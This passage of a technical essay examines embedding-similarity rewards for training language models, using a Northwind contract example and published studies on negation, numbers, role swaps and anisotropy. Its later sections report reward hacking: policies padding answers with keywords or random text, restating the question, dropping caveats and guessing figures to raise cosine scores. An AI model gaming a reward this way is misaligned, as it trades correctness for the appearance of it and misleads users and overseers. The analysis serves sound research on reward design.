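where n is the number of test answers and p the number of entries in the embedding. R² itself is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The adjusted version should never exceed 1, yet all 13 values do, ranging from 1.01 to 4.98. This happens when p is larger than n, which makes the last denominator negative, and a higher value then means a worse fit. If the test set had 300 answers (30% of 1,000), working backwards gives an R² of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for the LLM-based encoders. The older ones range from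 below zero to 0.8. The better encoders thus seem to record the number fairly well, as CLIP records "not", but cosine similarity gives it little weight.

A reward that gives partial credit should score a nearly right number above a very wrong one. Opitz and Michail tested whether embedding similarity does this, using short phrases such as "5 meters". They checked how often an encoder gave a measurement a more similar embedding to the numerically nearer of two others. The encoders averaged 68% and the best reached 75%, against 50% for guessing. The two encoders they examined most closely both placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. On 19 of the 24 encoders, similarity between numbers was more strongly associated with shared characters or tokens than with numerical closeness.

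For the Northwind contract, an encoder of this kind could score "90 days" above "29 days", since 90 differs from 30 in one digit and 29 differs in both. It could also score the faithful rewording lower for writing "thirty". Opitz and Michail compared digits with number words from zero to ten, plus one hundred, and found that the same two encoders barely treated them as equivalent. Units caused similar trouble. The highest similarity between a quantity and its conversion was about 0.9, for seconds and milliseconds on a Qwen3 encoder, although the two phrases mean the same thing. A developer who keeps an embedding reward for answers that contain figures should at least convert numbers and units to one format before embedding. This keeps right answers from losing reward over notation, but it doesn't penalise wrong figures.

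Opitz and Michail also tried to improve the similarity score by learning which parts of the embedding to emphasise. This raised average accuracy on held-out phrases from 67% to 68%. Even if a linear model can extract a number from an embedding, using it to produce a good similarity score is evidently harder.

### Names and roles

The Contoso copy puts the wrong party in the contract. A related error keeps both names but swaps their roles, as when "Northwind acquired Contoso" becomes "Contoso acquired Northwind". The toy encoder gives this pair a cosine of exactly 1, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Transformers account for word order, but the effect on the cosine is often small.

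Jina AI, which makes embedding models, gave some examples in an undated blog post. "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" scored 0.988 on its jina-embeddings-v3. "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse scored 0.946 on an older Jina model and 0.972 on a competitor's. The company picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often such scores occur. Jina AI also scrambled the words of 180 sentences and found that a larger encoder was only slightly more sensitive to word order than a smaller one from the same family.

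Li and colleagues' sentence-editing program also swaps roles, turning "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". In their larger test, across 29 encoders, the role-swapped sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase in 21% of cases, compared with 29% for negated sentences and 31% for sentences with an antonym. If a policy produced one faithful paraphrase and one role-swapped near-copy for each prompt, the wrong answer would receive at least as high a reward about a fifth of the time.

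That test has the word-overlap problem that Frias identified. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided it by using translations. It tested whether an encoder placed a foreign-language sentence closer to its correct English translation or to an altered version. Neither English sentence shares many words with the foreign one, so word overlap gives little advantage to either. In this setup, negation was consistently the easiest change to detect, and role swaps were among the harder ones.

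The two studies rank role swaps and negation in opposite orders. Word overlap probably accounts for part of the difference. The edits also differ. Li and colleagues swapped two random elements of the sentence's meaning graph, which can garble the sentence and push its embedding further away. Michail and colleagues swapped the one who acts with the one acted upon. Their results suggest that when word overlap is equal, a good encoder is more likely to detect a "not" than a reversal of these roles.

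They also found that encoders did worse on longer texts, even though only one sentence in each text was altered. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences in one collection and 16% lower in another. These averages cover many languages, including some that the encoders handle poorly, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to performance in English. The effect of length is consistent with the John Smith experiment, and it suggests that a reward based on embedding similarity is more likely to miss an error in a paragraph-long answer than in a single sentence.

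Some of the weakness may come from the language models that developers turn into encoders. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four models trained only to predict words, including BERT and Llama 2. It compared "the lawyer saved the author" with "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. People rated sentences as more similar when the roles matched, but the models' internal representations were more similar when the grammar matched. The passive also adds two words, so word overlap may have contributed. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did track the roles reliably, but this information had little influence on the overall representation. Contrastive training has to start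 from that representation when it turns such a model into an encoder.

A plain name swap such as the Contoso copy may be easier to detect than a wrong number. The toy model scores both copies at 0.89, but there are two reasons to expect a real encoder to separate them. First, a rare name is a strong clue to a text's topic, and someone who searches for Northwind wants documents about Northwind, so search training rewards an encoder for keeping company names apart. It rewards the encoder less for keeping apart two numbers that occur in thousands of unrelated documents. Second, a tokenizer is likely to split a rare name into several pieces, so changing the name replaces several token vectors, while changing "30" to "90" replaces only one.

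There is little evidence for this. The studies above measure exchanged roles, and none compares a swapped name with a changed number. One prediction about well-known names goes the other way. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, expects "Sydney" and "Canberra" to be indistinguishable as answers to a question about Australia's capital, since both are Australian cities that occur in similar texts. Marín gives this as an illustration and reports no measurement. Northwind and Contoso might be similarly hard to distinguish if they appear together throughout the company's contracts, and a policy that confuses two parties will usually pick another name from the same document.

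### Plausible errors in whole answers

The tests so far change one thing in a sentence. Language models make messier errors, and researchers have tried to use embeddings to detect these errors, which they call hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's output). *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) does this for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Its score is high when an answer is far from the documents. The score combines one minus the answer's highest cosine with any retrieved document, a similar score from an NLI model, and a check on individual words.

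Sinha chose the cut-off by conformal calibration, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that should catch a chosen share of new hallucinations. He scored several hundred hallucinated answers and put the cut-off just above the lowest 5% of scores, so about 95% of new hallucinations from the same source should exceed it. The calibration does not control how many faithful answers the check wrongly flags, so the informative result is the share it flags, called the false-positive rate.

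| Dataset | Source of the wrong answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers taken from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The check separated swapped answers from the originals perfectly, even though the replacements came from questions in the same subject area. On HaluEval, it flagged every faithful answer but passed 5.5% of the hallucinated ones, so those hallucinated answers matched the documents more closely than any faithful answer did. The embedding score alone gave the same result, as did a version using text-embedding-3-large, the encoder behind OpenAI's cosine metric. A cross-encoder flagged 99% of faithful answers, and a combination of two NLI models flagged 57%.

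A language model did much better at the same task. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini the document and the answer and asked it to reply "faithful" or "hallucination", which cost about two cents for 200 answers. The model flagged 7% of faithful answers, though an appendix says 11%. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, while the embedding method had been set to catch 95%, so the comparison is unfair. But Sinha estimates that the embedding method would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if it were set to catch 67%. He concludes that reasoning can solve the task. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote no reasoning, because it was asked only for the verdict and limited to ten tokens, so any checking of the facts happened inside the model.

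Sinha argues that newer models write wrong answers that stay close to the source, while older ones such as GPT-3 invent material that embeddings can detect. As support, he says that the pattern of scores on WikiBio is the reverse of that on HaluEval. But in his own figures, hallucinated answers have the higher average score on Natural Questions (0.493 against 0.110), HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302) and WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066). The gap is wider on WikiBio than on HaluEval, which does fit his explanation. Since 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts are hallucinated, only about 19 are faithful, which makes the 50% rate uncertain.

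The 100% figure shouldn't be applied to embedding rewards, because Sinha compared answers with retrieved documents, not reference answers. A document contains much that a correct answer leaves out, so even a perfect answer may be some distance from it in embedding space. The difference matters on HaluEval, where Marín found that the average cosine between right and wrong answers was between 0.10 and 0.78 on four encoders. A reward based on the right answer would therefore often put the wrong one well below a perfect match. Marín also found that the similarity between each answer and its question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.941. He attributes such results to traces left in the false answers, which ChatGPT wrote on instruction. RAGTruth is the better guide to what a policy will write, because models made its errors without being told to. On that dataset, Sinha's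 check was only slightly better than guessing.

Marín built a test with fewer such traces. A person who wasn't an expert answered 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory, making something up where necessary. Marín paired these answers with correct ones of similar length, and also had a language model write plausible false answers to the same questions. The cosine between a right answer and a wrong one is what an embedding reward would pay for the wrong one:

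| Encoder | Average cosine, person's wrong answers | Average cosine, model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gte-small | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The model's wrong answers score higher on every encoder, and a policy's errors are more likely to resemble those. The table doesn't establish that wrong answers would outscore correct ones, because Marín doesn't report scores for correct answers in different words. On gte-small, though, the average plausible falsehood scores only 0.04 below an exact copy of the reference, so a better answer can earn at most 0.04 more.

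Some errors were much easier to detect than others. Marín counted how often the right answer was closer to the question than the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. The rate was 88% in subjects where answers explain how something works. For example, one wrong answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR described the repair of misfolded proteins, so it used words that the right answer didn't. The rate was only 57% in technical subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern. One wrong answer about GROUP BY, a command that combines rows in a database, said that it divides a query among several machines. Its embedding was almost the same as the right answer's because it still read like a database manual.

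On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the same comparison had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer to the question. Marín notes that the true answers in this dataset tend to be longer and more hedged. A reward based on the true answer might therefore favour true answers here because of their style. He also claims that cosine similarity cannot in principle catch errors that keep the vocabulary and form of a correct answer, though he acknowledges that nobody has proved this. Frias's matched pairs show that good encoders catch some of these errors.

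Across these studies, cosine similarity drops when an error introduces unrelated vocabulary. The answer about the cafeteria would earn little reward, and an invented clause requiring a harbour authority to inspect Northwind's warehouses first would probably earn less than full reward. Similarity tends to stay high when an error leaves most of the correct sentence intact, such as by changing the number of days, naming the other party, or swapping the two parties.

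## Why all answers on one topic score high

In Marín's test, the same wrong answers scored higher on some encoders than on others, so the difference must come from the encoders. Some encoders give any two texts a high score, even unrelated ones, because all their embeddings point partly in the same direction. This tendency, called anisotropy, explains part of the high scores, and a shared topic explains more.

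### What every text has in common

Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and consists of two parts at right angles. One part is the same for all texts and has squared length m. The other part, the remainder, has squared length 1 − m and differs from text to text. If c is the cosine between the remainders of two texts, then

cos = m + (1 − m)c

With m = 0.6, two unrelated texts (c = 0) have a cosine of 0.6, and a pair with c = 0.9 has a cosine of 0.96. Differences also shrink, so a drop in c from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the cosine only from 0.96 to 0.92.

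A developer can easily measure m by averaging the embeddings of a large sample of texts and squaring the length of that average. m also equals the average cosine between random pairs of texts. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured it for 38 encoders using 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The average embedding had a length between 0.19 and 0.86, so m ranged from about 0.04 to 0.74. Most of the encoders were near the upper end, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately added ones with a large shared part, so their sample isn't typical.

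The shared part depends more on the encoder than on the texts. For one multilingual encoder, the average embedding over ten languages had a cosine of 0.973 with the average for English alone. Instructions can also change the shared part. When Ren and colleagues instructed the same encoder to classify each text, m rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Versions of one encoder can differ too. For example, m is about 0.67 for bge-base-en and 0.35 for its successor, bge-base-en-v1.5.

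Researchers first noticed the effect in embeddings of single words. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, improved several sets of word vectors by removing their average and a few dominant directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the word vectors inside BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early language models, occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words had a cosine similarity of almost 1.

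Contrastive training usually widens the cone, but the amount varies widely between models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, reports average cosines between random pairs of 0.996 for GPT-2, 0.70 for E5-large, 0.31 for BGE-large and 0.02 for all-mpnet-base. The last three are encoders that were all trained to compare texts. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, links the E5 family's high scores to a training setting called the temperature. The training loss divides each cosine by this number, which is 0.01 for E5, so a difference of 0.02 counts as 2. An encoder can therefore reach a low loss while keeping all its cosines in a narrow band near the top of the scale.

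### Whether anisotropy does harm

Taking a cosine at face value is misleading because the same cosine can correspond to very different human ratings on different encoders. Tacheny compared six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 on one encoder and 0.19 on another. A cut-off of 0.8, the default in the LlamaIndex grader that Frias audited, would accept 17.5% of the pairs on all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% on gte-base. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

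An encoder can give most pairs a high score and still rank them well. The ranking from e5-base agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.864, even though 82.6% of its cosines were at least 0.8. The ranking from all-mpnet-base-v2 agreed least, with 0.813, although its raw values were the closest to the human scale. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between ranking and raw values for BERT-type encoders, which give unrelated texts scores of 0.4 to 0.7. A search engine can still use such scores because it only needs the best matches at the top, but a program that needs a fixed cut-off can't.

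Parupudi argues that cosine similarity matches human labels less well when most of the variation between embeddings lies in a few directions, and that the average cosine doesn't measure this concentration. E5-large has a high average cosine, but no single entry in its embeddings accounts for more than 0.2% of the variance, compared with 41% for one entry in GPT-2's. Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from 19 encoders and compared their cosines with human labels again. The average rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417 for the nine encoders with concentrated variance. It fell by 0.014 for the other ten, because their strongest directions carried useful information.

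Some researchers think anisotropy is useful. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that spreading a model's representations more evenly during fine-tuning hurt its performance, and that spreading them less evenly helped. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that an even spread conflicts with the tight clusters that classifiers depend on. It acknowledges that more of the published evidence favours an even spread, though much of that evidence relies on poor measures of evenness.

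Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave encoders different instructions for the same texts. They measured how evenly the embeddings spread with IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions. One large encoder scored about 0.005 with instructions to classify and 0.078 with instructions to judge similarity. Classification benefits when texts of the same kind have similar embeddings, but a grader has to distinguish between answers to the same question, so findings about classification are a poor guide to rewards.

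### What texts on one topic have in common

The part that all texts share isn't the main reason for high scores, because even encoders that have almost none of it don't give wrong answers low scores. The formula gives c = (cos − m)/(1 − m), which estimates how similar Marín's wrong answers were to the right ones without the shared part. The table uses Marín's averages for the wrong answers that the language model wrote. The values of m come from Ren and colleagues, except the one for all-mpnet-base-v2, which is Parupudi's average for random pairs.

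| Encoder | m | Average cosine of wrong answers | c, without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

These are rough estimates, because real embeddings don't all contain the same amount of the shared part. But the gap between all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and bge-small shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.02, and the remaining similarity is high on every encoder. The wrong answers resemble the right ones because they discuss the same subject in similar words.

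The formula can be applied a second time. Let q be the share of the remainder that comes from the topic, and d the cosine between whatever is left. Then c = q + (1 − q)d, and

cos = m + (1 − m)(q + (1 − q)d)

With m = 0.6 and q = 0.5, any two texts on the topic score at least 0.8 unless d is negative. Only the remaining 0.2 can reflect the party, the number of days, the "not" and all the choices of wording.

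Every answer has roughly the same amount of the component that all text shares, so the policy can't raise its reward by adding more of it. The amount of the topic component can vary. An answer about the cafeteria has none of the contract's topic, and an answer that adds a sentence about something else has less of it. An answer full of the right keywords may have more than a plain sentence. "Northwind contract, early termination, notice period, 30 days" leaves out who may do what, but it would probably get a decent score. The reward therefore favors keywords until all the answers to a prompt are equally on topic. After that, the topic component also cancels out when the answers are compared, and only differences in wording and facts separate them.

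Encoders with well-spread embeddings still have this problem. For Parupudi's ten well-spread encoders, cosine scores had an average rank correlation of 0.593 with human labels on Quora question pairs, where the task is to spot duplicates. The correlation was only 0.236 on PAWS, a set of paraphrases and non-paraphrases that researchers made by scrambling words. Parupudi also tried other formulas for comparing embeddings, but even the best did no better than cosine on PAWS with these encoders.

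### Shifts, factors, thresholds and powers

A developer who sees rewards of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.96 in the training log may want to stretch them over a wider range. The simplest way is to multiply each reward r by a positive factor k and add a constant b. The advantage already ignores a constant, and it ignores the factor too, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor:

(kr − k × mean) / (k × std) = (r − mean) / std

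Anisotropy is a change of this kind, since m + (1 − m)c multiplies c by 1 − m and adds m. If every answer has the same shared part, the size of that part doesn't affect the training updates.

This holds only if the training program divides by the standard deviation and the embedding reward is the only term. Without the division, the factor k scales every update, as a change in the learning rate would. If the developer adds other rewards, k also sets the weight of the embedding reward relative to them. For example, if a correct format earns 1 point and the cosines within a group differ by at most 0.04, the format counts at least 25 times as much as the content, and stretching the cosines would correct this. The constant b still cancels in both cases.

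Two published formulas go further. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to write Tibetan headlines and to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They set a threshold τ at the level that the model had reached after some initial supervised training. An answer with cosine s earns 0 if s is at or below τ, and otherwise

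(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

so that training concentrates on improving answers that are already adequate. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trained small models to imitate a larger one and raised the cosine to a power α of at least 1, after setting negative values to zero. A higher power puts more weight on the answers with the highest similarity.

The next table applies both ideas to four of the Northwind answers. The cosines are invented and resemble those of an encoder with m = 0.6. The last three columns give the group-relative advantages.

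| Answer | Cosine | Plain cosine | Threshold of 0.8 | Eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated copy | 0.96 | +0.82 | +1.10 | +1.18 |
| 90-day copy | 0.92 | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.36 |
| Faithful rewording | 0.90 | +0.37 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.62 | −1.71 | −1.61 | −1.57 |

Above the threshold, the rule only shifts and scales the similarity, so the advantages would not have changed if all four answers had passed. The rule directly changes only the off-topic answer's reward, which is 0 instead of the −0.9 the formula would have given. This raises the group's mean, and the correct answer loses most of its advantage. A threshold of 0.93 would be worse, because only the negated copy would get a reward above 0.

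The power does similar damage by a different route. It stretches the gaps at the top of the range, where the negated copy leads. With a power of 20, the advantage of the faithful rewording becomes −0.41, and the update makes the correct answer less likely. (Plashchinsky used an older algorithm, PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network and doesn't compare answers within a group, so these exact figures apply only to group-relative training.)

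Neither formula puts the rewording above the negated copy, and no function that never decreases can, because a higher cosine can't lead to a lower reward. Tacheny used this property to make the six encoders comparable, fitting an increasing curve for each one that converts cosines into human similarity ratings. On e5-base, the average error of the scores fell from 0.354 to less than 0.02, while the order of the pairs stayed the same apart from a few ties. This helps with setting a cut-off, but a reward needs a different order. Switching encoders can change the order, since any two of the six gave different answers about which of two pairs was more similar in 8% to 15% of comparisons, but the second encoder won't necessarily handle the word "not" correctly.

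### Subtracting similarity to an average answer

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a reward that can change the order. They trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. Because any two explanations tended to have a high cosine, they averaged the embeddings of a random sample of explanations and subtracted each output's similarity to that average. If e is the embedding of the output, v that of the reference and b the average, all scaled to length 1, the reward before rescaling is

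cos(e, v) − cos(e, b) = e · (v − b)

The subtracted term cos(e, b) differs from answer to answer, so it does not shift every reward by the same amount. The reward measures how far the output points along v − b, the direction from the average explanation to this reference. Text that would suit almost any question is close to b, so it gets a lower reward.

Pappone and colleagues multiplied the result by 4 so that it would mostly fall between 0 and 1. The factor matters in their case because they added three other rewards, for getting the final answer right, using the right format and including written reasoning.

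Here is the same formula for the Northwind contract, again with invented cosines. The generic answer could be "The contract sets out how the parties may end it".

| Answer | Cosine with the reference | Cosine with the average answer | Reward (difference × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Negated copy | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Faithful rewording | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
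| Generic answer | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

By plain cosine, the generic answer narrowly beats the faithful rewording. The subtraction puts it far behind, which is a real improvement, since Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can score well under an embedding reward. The negated copy keeps its lead. It falls short of the exact copy by

(1 − cos(e, v)) − (cos(v, b) − cos(e, b))

before the multiplication. The first bracket is the gap in plain cosine, here 0.04. The second is the change in resemblance to the average answer, and adding a "not" hardly makes a sentence about Northwind's notice period more or less typical of contract answers. A denial could lose or gain a little this way, but not because it is false.

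With plain cosine, no text can score higher than a copy of the reference, but the subtraction changes this. The highest score now goes to an embedding that points exactly along v − b. If the reference has a cosine of 0.75 with the average, a copy of it scores 0.25 before rescaling, while the theoretical maximum is √(2 − 2 × 0.75), or about 0.71. Ordinary text may never get near that maximum, but an answer that exaggerates whatever is unusual about the reference, for example by repeating its rarest terms, could score higher than the reference itself.

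Much of the topic's effect also remains after the subtraction. Pappone and colleagues averaged over explanations from the whole dataset, so the subtraction discounts what exam explanations have in common, but not what all answers to one question about, say, enzymes share.

### Removing the mean and whitening

A developer can also correct the embeddings before comparing them. The mildest correction subtracts the average embedding μ from both the output's and the reference's, then rescales each to length 1:

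e′ = (e − μ) / ‖e − μ‖

An exact copy of the reference then still gets the maximum score of 1. If every embedding contains the same shared part, the new cosine is c. With m = 0.6, the negated copy's score falls from 0.96 to 0.90 and the faithful rewording's from 0.90 to 0.75. The new scores are again a shifted and scaled version of the old ones, so the advantages don't change. In practice, the ranking can change slightly because some texts contain more of the shared part than others.

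Ren and colleagues tested this correction and a variant that removes only the part of each embedding along μ. The variant clearly improved text classification on 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly worsened it on none. The gains were small. On the five encoders they studied most closely, the variant changed the average benchmark score by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points.

Whitening is more drastic. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the formula

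e′ = (e − μ) U D^(−1/2)

where the columns of U are the directions in which the embeddings of a sample of texts vary independently, and D contains the variance in each direction. In other words, whitening subtracts the mean and divides the position along each direction by the standard deviation in that direction. Strong directions shrink and weak ones grow until all have the same variance.

Whitening could help with negation because it can enlarge a weak signal, as Alshehri and colleagues did with CLIP. But they knew which part of the embedding to enlarge, whereas whitening enlarges every weak signal. For example, after the mean is subtracted, a reference might have a value of 0.60 in a topic direction with standard deviation 0.30, and 0.05 in each of three directions with standard deviation 0.05. One of these three records whether the sentence affirms or denies, and the other two record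 wording. A denial reverses the sign of the first, and a faithful rewording reverses the signs of the other two. Before whitening, the denial's cosine with the reference is 0.99 and the rewording's is 0.97. After whitening, they are 0.71 and 0.43, so the denial outscores the rewording by more than before. Whitening would work better if negation had its own direction with much less variance than the wording directions.

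Full whitening lowered the average benchmark score of each of the five encoders Ren and colleagues tested, by between 0.64 and 5.18 percentage points. The benchmarks cover tasks such as search and classification, so the results don't show whether whitening helps separate a denial from a paraphrase. *Correlation Is Not Enough* notes that whitening had reduced anisotropy on the standard similarity benchmarks, but that nobody had tested whether it separates pairs of texts that describe a cause and its effect in different fields from pairs that merely look alike.

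## How training can favour wrong answers

Advantages are relative, so a wrong answer's high score matters only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If right and wrong answers score alike, training does not make the error rarer, but it makes the error more common and the right answer less common when the wrong answer scores higher. The same encoder can cause the first problem on some prompts and the second on others, depending on which answers the policy writes.

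### A denial that outscores two correct answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the Northwind prompt. Two nearly copy the reference, but one of these has "may not" instead of "may". The other two are correct rewordings. The cosines are invented but plausible given earlier tests.

| Answer | Correct? | Cosine | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True near-copy | Yes | 0.98 | +1.16 |
| Negated near-copy | No | 0.95 | +0.82 |
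| First true rewording | Yes | 0.80 | −0.88 |
| Second true rewording | Yes | 0.78 | −1.10 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.8775 and a standard deviation of about 0.088. The three correct answers have an average advantage of −0.27. The update makes the denial more likely and both rewordings less likely.

This encoder is sensitive to "not", since it scores the true near-copy highest. But correcting the denial by removing "not" would raise the score by only 0.03. Changing the better rewording into the denial would raise it by 0.15, so matching the wording gains five times as much as correcting the fact.

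Over many updates, the outcome is less bad than the first update suggests. If each answer starts with a probability of 25% and each update multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's advantage, the denial's share rises to about 37% and then falls. By the time the better rewording is only a hundredth as likely as the true near-copy, the denial still makes up 31% of answers, and correct answers have fallen from 75% to 69%. After that, almost every group consists of near-copies. In a group of two true near-copies and two denials, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining gap of 0.03, giving the true ones an advantage of +1 and the denials −1, so training would then remove the denial quickly.

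A small difference in reward between true and false answers can therefore be enough for training to favour the true ones, if the answers differ in no other way. But the policy can only produce such answers if it can consistently write near-copies of the reference, which it never sees.

### What the policy can learn without the reference

Repeated passes over a small dataset might let the policy home in on particular references by trial and error, but that wouldn't help with new prompts. For those, it can only aim at the references that the prompt makes plausible. If e and v are again the embeddings of the answer and the reference, scaled to length 1, the reward is e · v. Its average over the plausible references, weighted by their probability, is

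expected reward = e · v̄

where v̄ is the average of their embeddings. Whatever the plausible references have in common survives in this average, while details that vary between them partly cancel out. The policy can therefore earn more by learning what the references in the dataset are generally like, even if it learns nothing about any particular contract.

A policy gains most dependably by copying the references' house style. If one team wrote all the references, they may all be single sentences that name the party first and use "end" rather than "terminate", and a policy that picks this up scores higher on every prompt. Copying a style is harmless in itself, and once every answer has it, it no longer affects the advantages. It becomes a problem when an element of the style bears on truth. If the references never express doubt, a policy that drops its caveats will tend to score higher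 whether or not it is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run whose reward added points for certain behaviours to points for a correct answer. At step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. That reward had separate terms, but a cosine also lets a gain in style make up for a loss in accuracy.

Repeating the question is also a safe way to earn reward. "Who may end the contract early, and with how much notice?" contains six of the reference's nine words. The toy encoder gives this question a cosine of 0.60 with the reference, compared with 0.28 for the faithful rewording. A real encoder would score the rewording much higher, but it would still raise the question's score for sharing the reference's topic.

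*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct and varied answers to school mathematics problems. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random text for variety. As a safeguard, the researchers multiplied the variety reward by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, but the model then added random text that was superficially related to the prompt. Restating a question can't earn the part of the reward that depends on the answer, so this strategy works best when added to a guess.

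Topic terms that aren't in the question are a gamble, but often a good one. In the toy model, an answer of m words, s of which are in the reference, has a cosine proportional to s/√m. Adding a word that has a probability q of being in the reference raises the expected cosine if

q > s(√((m + 1)/m) − 1) ≈ s/(2m)

A word is therefore worth adding if its chance of matching is more than half the answer's current share of matching words. If half the words match so far, any word with a chance of matching above roughly 25% is worth adding, so most of the added words could be wrong.

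Models behave like this under related rewards. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model rewarded for matching a reference list of emotions learned to list many emotions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) found that models rewarded for similarity between image and caption embeddings often produced ungrammatical captions with repeated words. Zhang and colleagues expected a multilingual encoder to reward text that mixes languages, so they added a separate reward for using a single language.

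In theory, cosine similarity limits the length of an answer, because every word that fails to match lowers the score. This wasn't enough for Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, whose work on translation is close to a pure embedding reward. Their encoder averages the vectors of word pieces, much like the toy encoder. With cosine similarity alone, nothing stopped the model from learning to write long sentences, often with repeated words. They tried penalising only translations longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones, so they multiplied the cosine by a factor that penalises any difference in length:

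exp(1 − longer length / shorter length)^0.25

A translation twice as long as its reference loses about 22% of its reward. This penalty stops padding from raising the reward, but false content of the right length can still raise it.

A grader that rewards coverage can encourage longer answers in a more harmful way. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions with lists of criteria. Without a deduction for incorrect content, the training reward was higher (0.780–0.802 against 0.751–0.753), but the average score on medical tests was lower (49.26 against 51.51). The answers were also longer, and the researchers suspect that extra content earned credit even when it was unsupported. Extra content does lower cosine similarity, but a false statement may lower it no more than an irrelevant one.

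In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise pairs of responses and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. Another language model measured the similarity. When the reward counted only how many of the human points appeared, the model wrote far too many criticisms. They switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched points, but after long training the model repeated identical criticisms. The similarity reward rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell.

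The policy can also learn whether references usually affirm or deny. Suppose that a share p of the plausible references say that Northwind may end the contract, that the others say it may not, and that the two versions have a cosine of c. Writing "may" earns p + (1 − p)c on average, and writing "may not" earns (1 − p) + pc. The difference is

(2p − 1)(1 − c)

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.95, answering "may" earns 0.04 more on average than answering "may not". A strict grader (c = 0) would also favour "may" if the policy had to guess, but the cosine gives the policy much less incentive to read the contract. Compared with a policy that checks, one that always writes "may" loses an average of 0.1 per prompt with a strict grader but only 0.005 with the cosine. Differences in wording could easily change the reward by more than that. The errors would fall on the contracts that Northwind may not end,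 where a wrong answer could lead it to break an agreement. This strategy is inferred from the geometry, and nobody seems to have measured it in training.

Training can also favour guessing a figure over leaving it out. A policy that hasn't learned the notice period could write "Northwind may end the contract with notice", which the toy encoder scores at 0.88. If the policy guesses a number instead, it scores 1 when right and 0.89 when wrong, so even a wrong guess scores slightly higher than the omission. The same could happen with names. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as an example of different names with similar embeddings.

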